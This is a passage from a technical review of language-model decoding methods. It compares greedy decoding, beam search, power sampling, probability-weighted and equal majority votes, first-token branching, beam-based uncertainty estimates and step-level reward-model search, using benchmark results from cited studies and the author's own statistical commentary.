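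Beam search scored lower than greedy decoding in the one comparison on ChartQA. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 83.1% with greedy decoding and 81.0%, 81.4% and 81.3% with beam widths of 3, 5 and 10. These differences are 1.4 to 1.7 unpaired standard errors, so they are weak evidence. The theorem doesn't explain them, and Chen and colleagues say it does not cover beam search. For answers of several tokens, the theorem is about the most probable complete answer, which greedy decoding may miss and beam search is more likely to find.

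They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 1,531 MMLU questions without images. Greedy decoding scored 73.2%, and six forms of sampling at temperature 1 scored 71.2% to 72.5%. The largest gap is about 1.2 unpaired standard errors. Plain sampling scored higher at temperature 2 (71.9%) than at temperature 1 (71.2%), although more randomness should not help, so differences of this size may be noise. Song and colleagues found a similarly small advantage for greedy decoding on MMLU-Redux.

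In these vision-language models, random sampling can lower scores by several points when the model must give a short answer. The results are a poor guide to how large the drop would be in a bigger text-only model, which may be more certain of its answers and doesn't have to read a chart first. A single beam search comparison on ChartQA is also too little evidence to conclude that beam search generally harms short answers.

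### When the written choice is not the likeliest letter

Chat-tuned models often begin their answers with something other than a letter, such as "Sure". Letter scoring ranks only the letters, so it may select a different option from the one the model would have chosen in writing. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the two differ on MMLU. They told each model to give only a single letter, generated its answer with greedy decoding, and used a trained classifier to identify its choice.

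| Chat-tuned model | Written choice differs from likeliest letter (%) | Accuracy of written choice (%) | Accuracy of likeliest letter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 51.4 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 35.3 | 47.6 | 40.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 13.2 | 55.6 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 9.0 | 66.3 | 65.9 |

The written answers were more accurate in every model, even though Llama-2-7B refused to answer every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject. The gap was larger in *Look at the Text* (2024), where Gemma-7B scored 50.8% on MMLU with written answers and 30.2% with letter probabilities.

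Some newer models also rarely begin their answers with an option letter. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* that the most probable first token of Llama-3.1-8B was a valid option letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions. Counting that token as the answer gave an accuracy of 6.4%, while choosing the most probable option letter gave 63.1%. Even a valid letter may not be the model's answer, because "A" may be the start of "A possible answer could be C".

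To get the model to answer with a letter, Cappelletti and colleagues began its reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The most probable next token of Llama-3.1-8B was then a valid letter 99.3% of the time and correct 64.0% of the time. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of valid letters rose only from 10.7% to 41.2%. When the opening works, the answer is a single token, so beam search and greedy decoding must agree. Without it, the model may write a whole sentence, and beam search could change its choice. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Cappelletti and colleagues tested whether it does.

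### A chain of thought before the letter

When a model reasons before answering a multiple-choice question, its answer letter depends on that reasoning. Beam search and greedy decoding can produce different reasoning and so different letters, even if each letter is almost certain once the reasoning is written.

Shi and colleagues compared fourteen decoding methods on tests that included CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. The prompt for the chat-tuned models ended with "Let's think step by step."

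| Test, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Greedy decoding (%) | Beam search (%) | Difference (points) | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.61 | 52.99 | +2.38 | 1.2 |
| StrategyQA | 59.89 | 60.41 | +0.52 | 0.4 |

The gains amount to about 29 questions out of 1,220 on CommonsenseQA and 12 out of 2,290 on StrategyQA. They do not show that search itself helps with these questions. On CommonsenseQA, all thirteen alternatives beat greedy decoding, and sampling at temperature 0.5 did best, with 53.56%. On StrategyQA, top-k sampling did best, with 60.80%. As on GSM8K, most of these methods had tuned settings.

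The prompt may also have been faulty. In the paper's printed prompt for both tests, each new question is followed by a stray worked answer about which item can absorb ink from a fountain pen. If the chat model received this text, it could help explain why the model scored 12 points below the base model on CommonsenseQA. The base model had proper worked examples, and beam search raised its score from 62.90% to 64.37%.

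Chen and colleagues found a larger gain when they tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, on the same three sets of questions about images. The model scored 54.1% on MMMU with greedy decoding and 59.8% with beam search, a difference of 2.4 unpaired standard errors. The gain was 1.7 points on BLINK and almost zero on ChartQA. Most of the MMMU gain probably came from the reasoning chains, because the score rose by about another point when beam search produced the chains and greedy decoding produced only the final answer. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that beam search can matter on a multiple-choice test when the model reasons first.

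### TruthfulQA with two options

TruthfulQA also has multiple-choice versions, but their scores aren't evidence of how truthfully a model writes. The original single-answer version pairs one true answer with four or five false ones. A program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers, so no decoding takes place. Many researchers instead began to show the model all the options and ask it to pick one. In that format, a model can do well by picking the odd one out, because several false options may paraphrase the same misconception.

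The benchmark's creators therefore published a version with two options, one true and one false. The false option states the misconception that the question targets, and the two options match in length and format where possible. Nearly all the models they tested did better with two options than with the longer list. If the models had relied on picking the odd one out, the longer list should have helped them, so the older scores are probably sound.

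Neither version shows whether beam search makes a model repeat more misconceptions. If a program compares probabilities, there is no search. If the model replies with just a letter, beam search and greedy decoding return the same one. The model also sees the true answer beside the misconception, so it only has to recognize the truth, not produce it. A model might choose the true option but still write the misconception when it answers freely, where common wording can give the misconception an advantage. Only the free-text version of TruthfulQA can show that effect.

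## Whether more probable answers are more often correct

Across different questions, a model's more probable answers are usually correct more often. This link mostly disappears when comparing several answers to the same question, except on competition mathematics. Beam search chooses among answers to the same question, so the link across questions is little reason to use it.

### Four ways to compare probability with correctness

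The main evidence comes from Zenn and Geiping, who ran their eight decoding methods on fourteen models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Half were base models and half were chat-tuned, and none had more than about 8 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were MATH500, GPQA, HumanEval, three subjects from MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions) and IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit. They compared probability with correctness in four ways.

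| What varies | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question | A model answers 500 questions once each. Are its more probable answers correct more often? | Usually yes, most strongly on MATH500 |
| The answer to one question | A model answers one question 32 times. Are its more probable attempts correct more often? | On average no, except on MATH500 |
| The setting of one method | A user lowers top-k from 32 to 8, and the answers become more probable. Does accuracy rise? | About as often as it falls |
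| The decoding method | A user switches to a method that finds more probable answers. Does accuracy rise? | Not consistently |

### Answers to different questions

For the first comparison, Zenn and Geiping sorted a model's answers to a whole benchmark by log-probability and split them into ten equal groups. They correlated each group's average log-probability with its share of correct answers. With Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, the correlation was close to 1, meaning that accuracy rose almost linearly with log-probability. The correlation was positive but weaker on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. On IFEval, base models had negative correlations and chat-tuned models had small positive ones. The decoding method made little difference to these results.

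Grouping makes the link look stronger than it is for individual answers. Suppose accuracy rises evenly across ten groups, from 45% in the least probable to 54% in the most probable. The correlation is then 1 across the groups but only about 0.06 across individual answers. When Zenn and Geiping used the ranks of individual answers instead, they found the same pattern across benchmarks, with less extreme correlations.

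The link between an answer's probability and its correctness tended to be stronger where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of model, method and benchmark, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of this link was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for chat-tuned models.

Differences in problem difficulty could produce much of this pattern. A model may solve an easy problem in a few steps that it assigns high probability, and produce a long, wrong solution to a hard one with lower probability at each step. Length alone does not explain the pattern, though, because dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens hardly changed the rank correlations.

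### Answers to the same question

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of its attempts, with log-probabilities around −20, and a hard problem in 20% of its attempts, with log-probabilities around −80. Across both problems, a more probable answer is much more likely to be correct. But a search only compares answers to the same problem. If right and wrong attempts at each problem have the same log-probabilities, picking the most probable attempt leaves accuracy at 90% on the easy problem and 20% on the hard one.

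Zenn and Geiping tested whether real models behave this way by drawing 32 answers to each question at temperature 0.25 and correlating probability with correctness within each set of 32. The correlations varied widely between questions but centered on zero for both base and chat-tuned models, with about as many positive as negative. Only MATH500 had a clearly positive average.

The correlation tended to be higher on questions that the model answered correctly more often, although the ranges overlapped a lot. This fits the distinction between scattered and shared errors, since when the model usually gets a question wrong, its most probable attempt may well contain its usual mistake.

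These samples provide little evidence about very improbable answers, because a temperature of 0.25 already excludes most of them. In direct comparisons, sampling at temperature 1 usually scores below greedy decoding, so avoiding improbable tokens helps. Once a method avoids them, making the answer still more probable seems to help little outside mathematics.

### Changing the setting or the method

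Changing a method's setting almost always changed how probable its answers were, but when the answers became more probable, accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No setting was best for every model and benchmark.

Zenn and Geiping used sampling at temperature 0.25 as the baseline and gave every other method its best setting, chosen after seeing the scores. Even with that advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline, including best-of-N, the simplest way to choose by probability. Best-of-N draws up to 32 answers and returns the most probable.

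Beam search's answers were less probable than the baseline's and often less accurate. This is weaker evidence against beam search than it seems, because Zenn and Geiping tried only widths of 1, 2 and 3. They also normalized for length, so the search selected for high average log-probability per token rather than high total probability. Its outputs were also unusually long, which lowers their total probability.

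Length normalization explains the low probabilities better than it explains the low accuracy. When Zenn and Geiping measured probability per token, which length-normalized beam search is designed to maximize, many of the beam search results changed from less probable to more probable but were still less accurate.

The limit of 3,072 tokens per output may have lowered accuracy too, because a long output that reaches the limit before giving its final answer is probably marked wrong. Beam search of width 1 is greedy decoding, which should behave much like sampling at temperature 0.25. If the best of the three widths still did clearly worse, the implementation may be partly responsible. The paper shows changes in accuracy as shaded colors and gives no scores by beam width, so the size of the loss is hard to judge. The gains that Bilal and colleagues found on MATH500 came from a wider beam, of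 width 8.

### Power sampling

Beam search and best-of-N try to return the most probable text. Power sampling makes probable texts more common but still chooses at random. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing each whole text y with probability

P_α(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ P(y′ | x)^α

where the sum runs over all possible texts y′. A power α of 1 gives ordinary sampling. As α rises without limit, the method always returns the mode.

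Two earlier examples show when power sampling should help. In the first, the correct year has a probability of 0.30 and ten wrong years have 0.05 each. In the second, three correct solutions to the egg problem have probabilities of 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13, and one wrong solution has 0.20. The table shows how often power sampling would return the correct answer, assuming every other text is too improbable to matter once α is above 1.

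| Power α | Correct year | Correct answer to the egg problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary sampling) | 30% | 42% |
| 2 | 78% | 60% |
| 4 | 99% | 42% |
| No limit (the mode) | 100% | 0% |

The first column illustrates the argument in *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) that a higher power in power sampling helps when the wrong answers are scattered, even if together they are more probable than the correct answer. In the second column, a moderate power removes scattered errors, but a high power favors the wrong solution because that solution has the highest individual probability.

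Power sampling with α = 4 is not the same as sampling at temperature 0.25, although both raise probabilities to the fourth power. A low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Power sampling also takes account of what can follow. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), it gives each possible next token v the weight

P(v | text so far)^α × Σ P(continuation | text so far, v)^α

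where the sum covers every way the text could continue after v. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. The second is larger when a token leads to a few probable continuations than when it leads to many improbable ones.

Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each text that begins with A then has a probability of 0.2, and the text that begins with B has 0.4. Ordinary sampling returns the B text 40% of the time. At temperature 0.25 this falls to 16%, because A is the more probable first token. Power sampling with α = 4 returns the B text 84% of the time.

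A program can't add up every continuation, so Karan and Du approximate the result by repeated rewriting. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature. The program then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the two versions. The program tends to keep the more probable version but sometimes accepts a less probable one, with a probability that would produce the right distribution if the process continued long enough. After ten attempts, the model writes the next block. For answers of average length on MATH500, this method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

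Accuracy rose in all nine comparisons with low-temperature sampling. The two Qwen models are base models, and Phi-3.5-mini is chat-tuned.

| Model | MATH500, low temperature (%) | MATH500, power (%) | HumanEval, low temperature (%) | HumanEval, power (%) | GPQA, low temperature (%) | GPQA, power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 74.8 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.8 | 70.6 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
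| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 47.8 | 50.8 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

The gains range from 1.5 to 14.7 points. Karan and Du emphasize larger gains, of up to 51.9 points, but those are measured against ordinary sampling at temperature 1, and lowering the temperature alone gives much of that improvement. Only three of the nine gains in the table are at least two unpaired standard errors, although it would be surprising for all nine to be positive by chance. The comparison doesn't include beam search, or a majority vote with the same amount of computation.

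Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best on MATH500 and that accuracy changed little above α = 2. They say that maximizing probability is not necessarily the best way to reason, though more probable solutions were more often correct in their experiments.

Later versions are much faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial texts in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the target distribution, and periodically replaces low-weight texts with copies of better ones. It runs up to 17.6 times as fast as the original method, with reported accuracy at least as good. *Scalable Power Sampling* estimates the second factor in the formula by sampling a few continuations of each candidate. This cuts the delay more than tenfold, and the paper reports accuracy as good as that of models trained by reinforcement learning.

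Zenn and Geiping tested both versions on a wider range of models and benchmarks and got less encouraging results. Both versions reliably found more probable answers than low-temperature sampling did, but those answers were not always more accurate. Power-SMC had its clearest advantage on MATH500, the only benchmark where more probable answers to the same question also tended to be better. Power sampling therefore looks promising for mathematics, but these results don't support using it for every kind of question.

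### Votes weighted by probability

When a majority vote weights each solution by its probability, a few solutions can outweigh all the others. For example, a solution with a log-probability of −20 is 148 times as probable as one with a log-probability of −25, so it gets 148 times the weight.

Zenn and Geiping found that equal votes among low-temperature samples usually gave better results than votes weighted by probability. This fits their finding that probability is a poor guide to correctness among answers to the same question. Voting among answers from Power-SMC instead of low-temperature samples mostly raised accuracy on MATH500 and lowered it on GPQA and MMLU.

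Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found larger losses with newer models. They drew eight solutions per problem at temperature 1 and weighted each vote by the cube of the solution's probability. This imitates a vote among solutions from power sampling with α = 4, since ordinary sampling already draws solutions in proportion to their probability. The table shows their results on LiveAoPSBench, a set of recent competition mathematics problems, and PHYSICS, a set of university physics problems.

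| Test and model | One sample (%) | Equal votes (%) | Weighted votes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench, Ministral-3-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 |
| PHYSICS, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| PHYSICS, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 |
| PHYSICS, Ministral-3-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 |

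Votes weighted by probability did worse than equal votes in all six cases. On a programming test, where the method chose the program most similar to the others, weighting helped two models and hurt one. Weighted votes still beat a single random sample in seven of the nine cases overall, so probability was somewhat useful, but counting how many solutions agreed was usually more informative.

Solution length may explain much of the largest loss, 18.5 points with Nemotron. Yang and colleagues weighted solutions by total log-probability without normalizing for length, and solutions could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Short solutions therefore probably received more weight, including some that skipped necessary work.

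Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to the same mechanism as in the egg problem. In one typical setting, weighting raised the correct answer's average share of the probability from 0.433 to 0.464. But the strongest wrong answer gained more, so the correct answer's average lead of 0.132 became a deficit of 0.072. Weighting would therefore make a single draw from the solutions slightly more likely to be correct, but a vote among them less likely to be.

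Milder weights avoided most of the damage. Yang and colleagues ranked the eight solutions by probability and limited how much extra weight the top ones could get. This method beat equal votes in five of the nine cases, tied in one and lost the other three by about one point at most. Probability may therefore be useful as a small adjustment to a vote.

### Using the beam to measure doubt

The alternatives in a beam can help to identify doubtful answers, even if the top answer is no better than the one from greedy decoding. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, estimate doubt by checking how far the alternatives disagree with the answer that the model gives. If b₁ to b_M are the texts in the beam and a is the answer, then

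doubt(a) = Σ wᵢ × (1 − s(bᵢ, a)), with wᵢ = P(bᵢ | x) / Σ P(bⱼ | x)

where s is a similarity in meaning between 0 and 1, computed by a separate model. The weights wᵢ add up to 1 and prevent improbable alternatives from counting as much as probable ones.

Suppose a user asks a model for Australia's capital, and the beam contains "Sydney" with probability 0.35, "Canberra" with 0.30 and "Melbourne" with 0.10. If the three answers have no similarity in meaning, the doubt is 0.40 / 0.75, or 0.53. Beam search and greedy decoding both return "Sydney", but the high doubt gives the user a reason to check. If "Sydney" had a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.03 each, the doubt would be 0.07.

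The usual method measures disagreement among random samples, which often repeat one another when answers are short. In tests with Gemma 3 4B, 30% to 50% of samples were duplicates when answers had two to four tokens. For one trivia question about a disease, beam search of width 10 found "tuberculosis", which had a probability of 0.15, but none of the ten random samples did.

A beam has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out every text that it doesn't contain. Fadeeva and colleagues show that its estimate has a smaller expected squared error than one from M samples when

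(1 − m) × |D_in − D_out| < σ / √M

Here m is the total probability of the texts in the beam, D_in and D_out are the average disagreement with the answer inside and outside the beam, and σ is the standard deviation of the disagreement over all texts. They conclude that the beam is always better if m exceeds 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 84% for M = 10 candidates.

That threshold is too low for a guarantee, because the derivation uses the largest possible σ where it needs the smallest. Suppose the beam has 85% of the probability, every text in it agrees with the answer, and every other text disagrees. The true disagreement is 0.15 and the beam's estimate is zero, so its error is 0.15. Ten random samples have a typical error of √(0.15 × 0.85 / 10), or 0.11. A threshold of M/(M + 1), or 91% for ten candidates, does guarantee an advantage.

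Only 22.7% of TriviaQA questions met even the 84% condition with the Gemma base model. A beam can still give the better estimate below either threshold, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

Fadeeva and colleagues tested it on six sets of short-answer questions. Two required recall, two came with a text to read, and two were multiple-choice tests on which the models wrote out the chosen option. The score in the table measures how well a method ranks answers from doubtful to reliable. It is 0 for discarding answers at random and 1 for discarding the worst answers first. The method in the last column multiplies the beam's estimate by the answer's negative log-probability.

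| Model | Answer's probability alone | Disagreement among samples | Disagreement in the beam | Beam and probability combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.410 | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.521 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat-tuned | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.426 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.471 | 0.630 | 0.650 | 0.615 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat-tuned | 0.292 | 0.206 | 0.252 | 0.345 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.376 | 0.477 | 0.478 | 0.473 |
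| Qwen 3 8B, chat-tuned | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.355 | 0.347 |

Averaged over the six sets, scores were higher with the beam than with random samples for every model, though barely so for the Qwen base model. The answer's own probability was already somewhat informative, as Zenn and Geiping's results across questions would suggest, but the beam's alternatives usually added information. Most of the gains were small compared with the margins of error, and some scores were lower with the beam. With the chat-tuned Gemma model on TriviaQA, the score fell from 0.549 with samples to 0.413 with the beam.

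The advantage was clearest for very short answers. In a test with the Gemma base model, it became negligible when answers reached about seven tokens, a length at which random samples contain fewer duplicates. Fadeeva and colleagues did not test long answers, so their results don't show whether beam search is a good way to measure uncertainty about a chain of thought.

The method also can't reveal uncertainty when the model is confidently wrong. Asked who plays Charlie in the *Santa Clause* films, the Gemma base model answered Tim Allen, who plays Charlie's father. The correct answer, Eric Lloyd, ranked last of the ten answers in the beam, with a probability of 0.004 against 0.318 for Tim Allen. The estimated uncertainty was 0.31 with the beam and 0.43 with random samples, so in this case the beam made the wrong answer look more reliable.

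## Search guided by votes and step-by-step scorers

Beam search explores several continuations and uses probability to choose among them. Researchers have replaced probability with a count of final answers, a measure of confidence in the answer, or a separate model that checks each step. On mathematics problems, these changes have often raised accuracy more than switching from greedy decoding to ordinary beam search. They can still select a wrong answer when the model's usual mistake gets the most votes or the highest score.

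### Majority vote

A majority vote ignores the probability of each solution and counts final answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for chains of thought. The program prompts the model to reason step by step, samples m solutions and extracts the final answer from each. For arithmetic, this is the first number after "The answer is". The program then returns the answer a with the highest count

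votes(a) = Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, and 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Different routes to the same answer add up, so a vote would return 18 in the egg problem, where a search for the most probable chain returns 26.

In one GSM8K question, the task is to find the distance between Henry's two stops on a 60-mile bike trip. He stops first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, the base model PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both distances from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

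Voting among 40 samples per question raised PaLM-540B's GSM8K score from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. The score of the weakest model, UL2-20B, rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. With an early GPT-3 model, returning the most probable sample gave a much smaller gain than voting.

Wang and colleagues compared voting with beam search on UL2-20B, using MultiArith and AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five options each. The number of paths in the table is the beam width or the number of samples.

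| Test and method | 1 path (%) | 5 paths (%) | 10 paths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, most probable text in the beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 |
| AQuA, vote among the beam's texts | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| AQuA, vote among samples | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 |
| MultiArith, most probable text in the beam | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| MultiArith, vote among the beam's texts | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| MultiArith, vote among samples | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

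Voting among samples clearly beat beam search on AQuA, but the two were about equal on MultiArith. Even the AQuA result is weak evidence about reasoning, because random guessing would score 20% and UL2-20B did little better. On AQuA, voting among the beam's own texts worked less well than voting among samples. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, since the texts in a beam are often nearly identical.

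Llama-2-7B-Chat allows a more useful comparison because it can solve a fair share of GSM8K. Shi and colleagues used each of six sampling methods to generate 20 solutions per question, then took a vote on the answer. At their best settings, the methods scored between 35.6% and 37.76%, compared with 28.81% for beam search. The largest gap is 9 points, or about 4.9 unpaired standard errors, so tuning and luck are unlikely to explain it.

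The best settings for a vote were more random than those for a single answer. With temperature sampling, the vote scored 34.0% at a temperature of 0.5, which was best for single answers, and 36.9% at 0.9. A higher temperature makes each solution less reliable, but it also makes the mistakes more varied, so a wrong answer rarely gets the most votes.

The vote used 20 complete solutions, while beam search followed 4 or 8 at a time, so the vote processed 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens if the solutions were equally long. Accuracy rose with the number of samples, so the gap would presumably be smaller than 9 points if both methods used the same amount of computation. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 samples, which give most of the benefit in most cases.

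Voting also needs final answers that a program can compare. Numbers and option letters are easy to compare, but biographies and explanations are much harder.

### When a vote strengthens a common error

Voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be chosen, so it helps when that answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. If a question has only two plausible answers and each sample is right with probability 0.6, a vote among 21 samples is right 83% of the time. If each sample is right with probability 0.4, the vote is right 17% of the time, which is worse than a single sample. Adding more samples moves the first figure toward 100% and the second toward 0%.

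The large gains on GSM8K show that the improvements outweighed the losses there, but not how many questions got worse.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example of several answers sharing an error. The base model PaLM-2 Large was asked for the price of 16 glasses when one glass costs $5 and every second glass costs 60% of that. The correct total is 8 × $5 + 8 × $3, or $64. Of the five answers printed in the paper, one works through the discount and reaches $64. The other four give $60 without any working, so a vote among the five would return $60.

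People normally take a majority vote over random samples from a prompt that asks for reasoning, and these answers were not produced that way. The example shows how a vote can fail, but not how often it does.

### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou's own method picks the $64. It looks at the ten most probable first tokens, continues each one with greedy decoding, and compares the ten finished texts by the model's confidence in the final answer. If that answer has m tokens, then

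confidence = (1/m) × Σₜ (pₜ − qₜ)

where pₜ and qₜ are the highest and second-highest next-token probabilities at token t of the answer. The words before the answer don't enter the formula. In the glasses example, the $64 answer had a confidence of 0.994, and the four $60 answers had between 0.029 and 0.058. A variant adds up the confidence of all texts that give the same answer, and it also picks $64, by 0.994 to 0.177.

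Wang and Zhou tested the method on GSM8K with the base model Mistral-7B. The prompt contained only the question, with no worked examples and no request for reasoning.

| Method | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 4.9 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 6.7 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 7.5 |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 |
| Majority vote, 10 samples | 12.9 |
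| First-token branching, 10 paths | 25.1 |

Beam search scored 3.2 points below greedy decoding, a gap of about three unpaired standard errors. One likely reason is that shorter texts tend to have higher sequence probability, so a wide beam would make the model even less likely to write out its reasoning.

Wang and Zhou showed the effect of the selection rule more directly by generating ten paths per question with PaLM-2 Large and ranking the same paths in three ways. The questions were the first 100 from GSM8K and a set about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

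| How the program chose | GSM8K, first 100 (%) | Even or odd birth year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding only | 44 | 57 |
| Highest sequence probability | 37 | 55 |
| Highest length-normalized probability | 51 | 57 |
| Highest confidence in the final answer | 72 | 95 |

The paths were the same in the last three rows, so the gains of 21 and 38 points over length-normalized probability come entirely from how a path was chosen. On the birth-year questions, having ten candidates helped little without a good way to choose among them.

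The method works largely by finding texts that contain reasoning. On the 100 GSM8K questions, the most confident path included a chain of thought 88% of the time. As this would suggest, the method's advantage over voting shrank when the prompt already asked for a chain of thought. With that prompt, Mistral-7B scored 40.2% with branching and 39.4% with a vote among ten samples, while PaLM-2 Large scored 78.6% with branching and 85.3% with the vote. The variant that adds up confidence scored highest on both models, at 48.4% and 87.0%, but it is a kind of weighted vote.

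Instruction tuning also reduced the gain on GSM8K. Branching raised the accuracy of an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 31.2% to 38.2%, a gain of 7.0 points, compared with 15.2 for the base model. Wang and Zhou found that the tuned model still sometimes answered without reasoning. Recent chat models usually reason about arithmetic unprompted, so branching probably helps them less.

### Models that score each step

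A process reward model is a separate model that reads a partial solution and estimates whether its steps are correct. Developers can train one on human judgments of individual steps, but it may not work well on another model's solutions. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one on a public set of human judgments of GPT-4's solutions. When they used it to choose among solutions from their own PaLM 2 model, it was easy to exploit, so wrong solutions could score well. They suspected that the two models' solutions were too different.

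They instead trained a scorer without human judgments. PaLM 2 writes several random completions from each step of a solution, and the share that reaches the correct answer becomes that step's target score. For example, if 6 of 16 completions succeed, the target is 0.375. This score estimates the model's chance of finishing correctly from that point.

A program can use these scores to run beam search over whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* describes a version in which each step is about a paragraph long. With a width of 4, the model samples four possible next steps for each of four partial solutions. The scorer rates all 16, and the program keeps the best four and repeats. Scoring more candidates raises the chance of finding a good step, but also the chance that the scorer overrates a bad one.

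### Why the best of many scores is too high

The paper analyzes this danger with a simple model. Among n candidates, one is right and the rest are equally wrong. The right one is better by a quality gap D, and the scorer adds a random error with standard deviation s to each score. The right candidate's score is as likely to be too high as too low. The best score among the wrong candidates is usually too high, because it tends to belong to a candidate with a lucky error. On average, it exceeds that candidate's true quality by about

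s × √(2 ln(n − 1))

This inflation stays below the quality gap as long as

n < 1 + exp(D² / 2s²)

The paper treats the right-hand side as the largest useful number of candidates. Since a beam of width k produces k² candidates, the largest useful width is the square root of that limit, rounded down. If D equals s, the limit is about 2.6 candidates, so the largest useful width is 1, which amounts to no search. If D is 2.33 times s, the limit is about 16 candidates and the width is 4. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore justify a much wider search.

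The limit is stricter than the model requires, because the formula for the inflation is accurate only for very large pools. The best of three random errors averages about 0.85s, while the formula gives 1.48s. So when D equals s, the right candidate in a pool of four still has a higher expected score than the best wrong one, which allows a width of 2. When D/s is 2.33, the exact averages allow about 60 candidates and a width of 7.

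Exceeding the limit also doesn't make search worse than a random choice. If D equals s and the pool has four candidates, the right one gets the top score 55% of the time, while a random choice is right 25% of the time. With 16 candidates, the figures are 26% and 6%. In this model, the top-scoring candidate is more likely to be right than a random one whenever D is above zero. For search to do worse than a single sample, the scorer would have to score wrong steps higher than right ones on average, which is a shared error and not random noise.

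### The same search with two scorers

The paper tested its theory on 5,975 questions from MR-BEN, a benchmark that covers ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. Three chat-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ran the same search with two scorers. One was the model's own perplexity, a measure based on the average log-probability per token. The other was Math-Shepherd, a process reward model with 7 billion parameters. The table compares widths of 1 and 4.

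| Model and scorer | Width 1 (%) | Width 4 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, own perplexity | 71.3 | 71.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own perplexity | 59.7 | 54.3 | −5.4 |
| Mistral-7B, own perplexity | 42.4 | 38.5 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, process reward model | 71.7 | 75.1 | +3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, process reward model | 59.2 | 65.4 | +6.2 |
| Mistral-7B, process reward model | 42.3 | 51.2 | +8.9 |

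The comparisons here use the paper's standard errors and ignore that the methods were tested on the same questions. Each gain with the process reward model is about two standard errors. The losses with perplexity are 1.5 standard errors for Llama and 1.2 for Mistral, so they could be due to chance. At width 4, the process reward model beat perplexity by 3.7 to 12.7 points, or 1.9 to 2.8 standard errors. These results are good evidence that the choice of scorer matters, but weaker evidence that search guided by perplexity hurts performance.

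The width 1 baseline here is sampling at temperature 0.7, so the gains over greedy decoding could be smaller than the table suggests. This baseline also makes the perplexity results more surprising, because preferring probable steps should have removed some of the randomness of sampling and the errors it causes.

The paper averaged perplexity over the prompt as well as the solution, which may explain part of this failure. A question is usually harder to predict than the model's own text, so a longer solution can score better even if the extra steps add nothing. The result is therefore a poor guide to ordinary beam search, which ranks tokens and may normalize for length differently.

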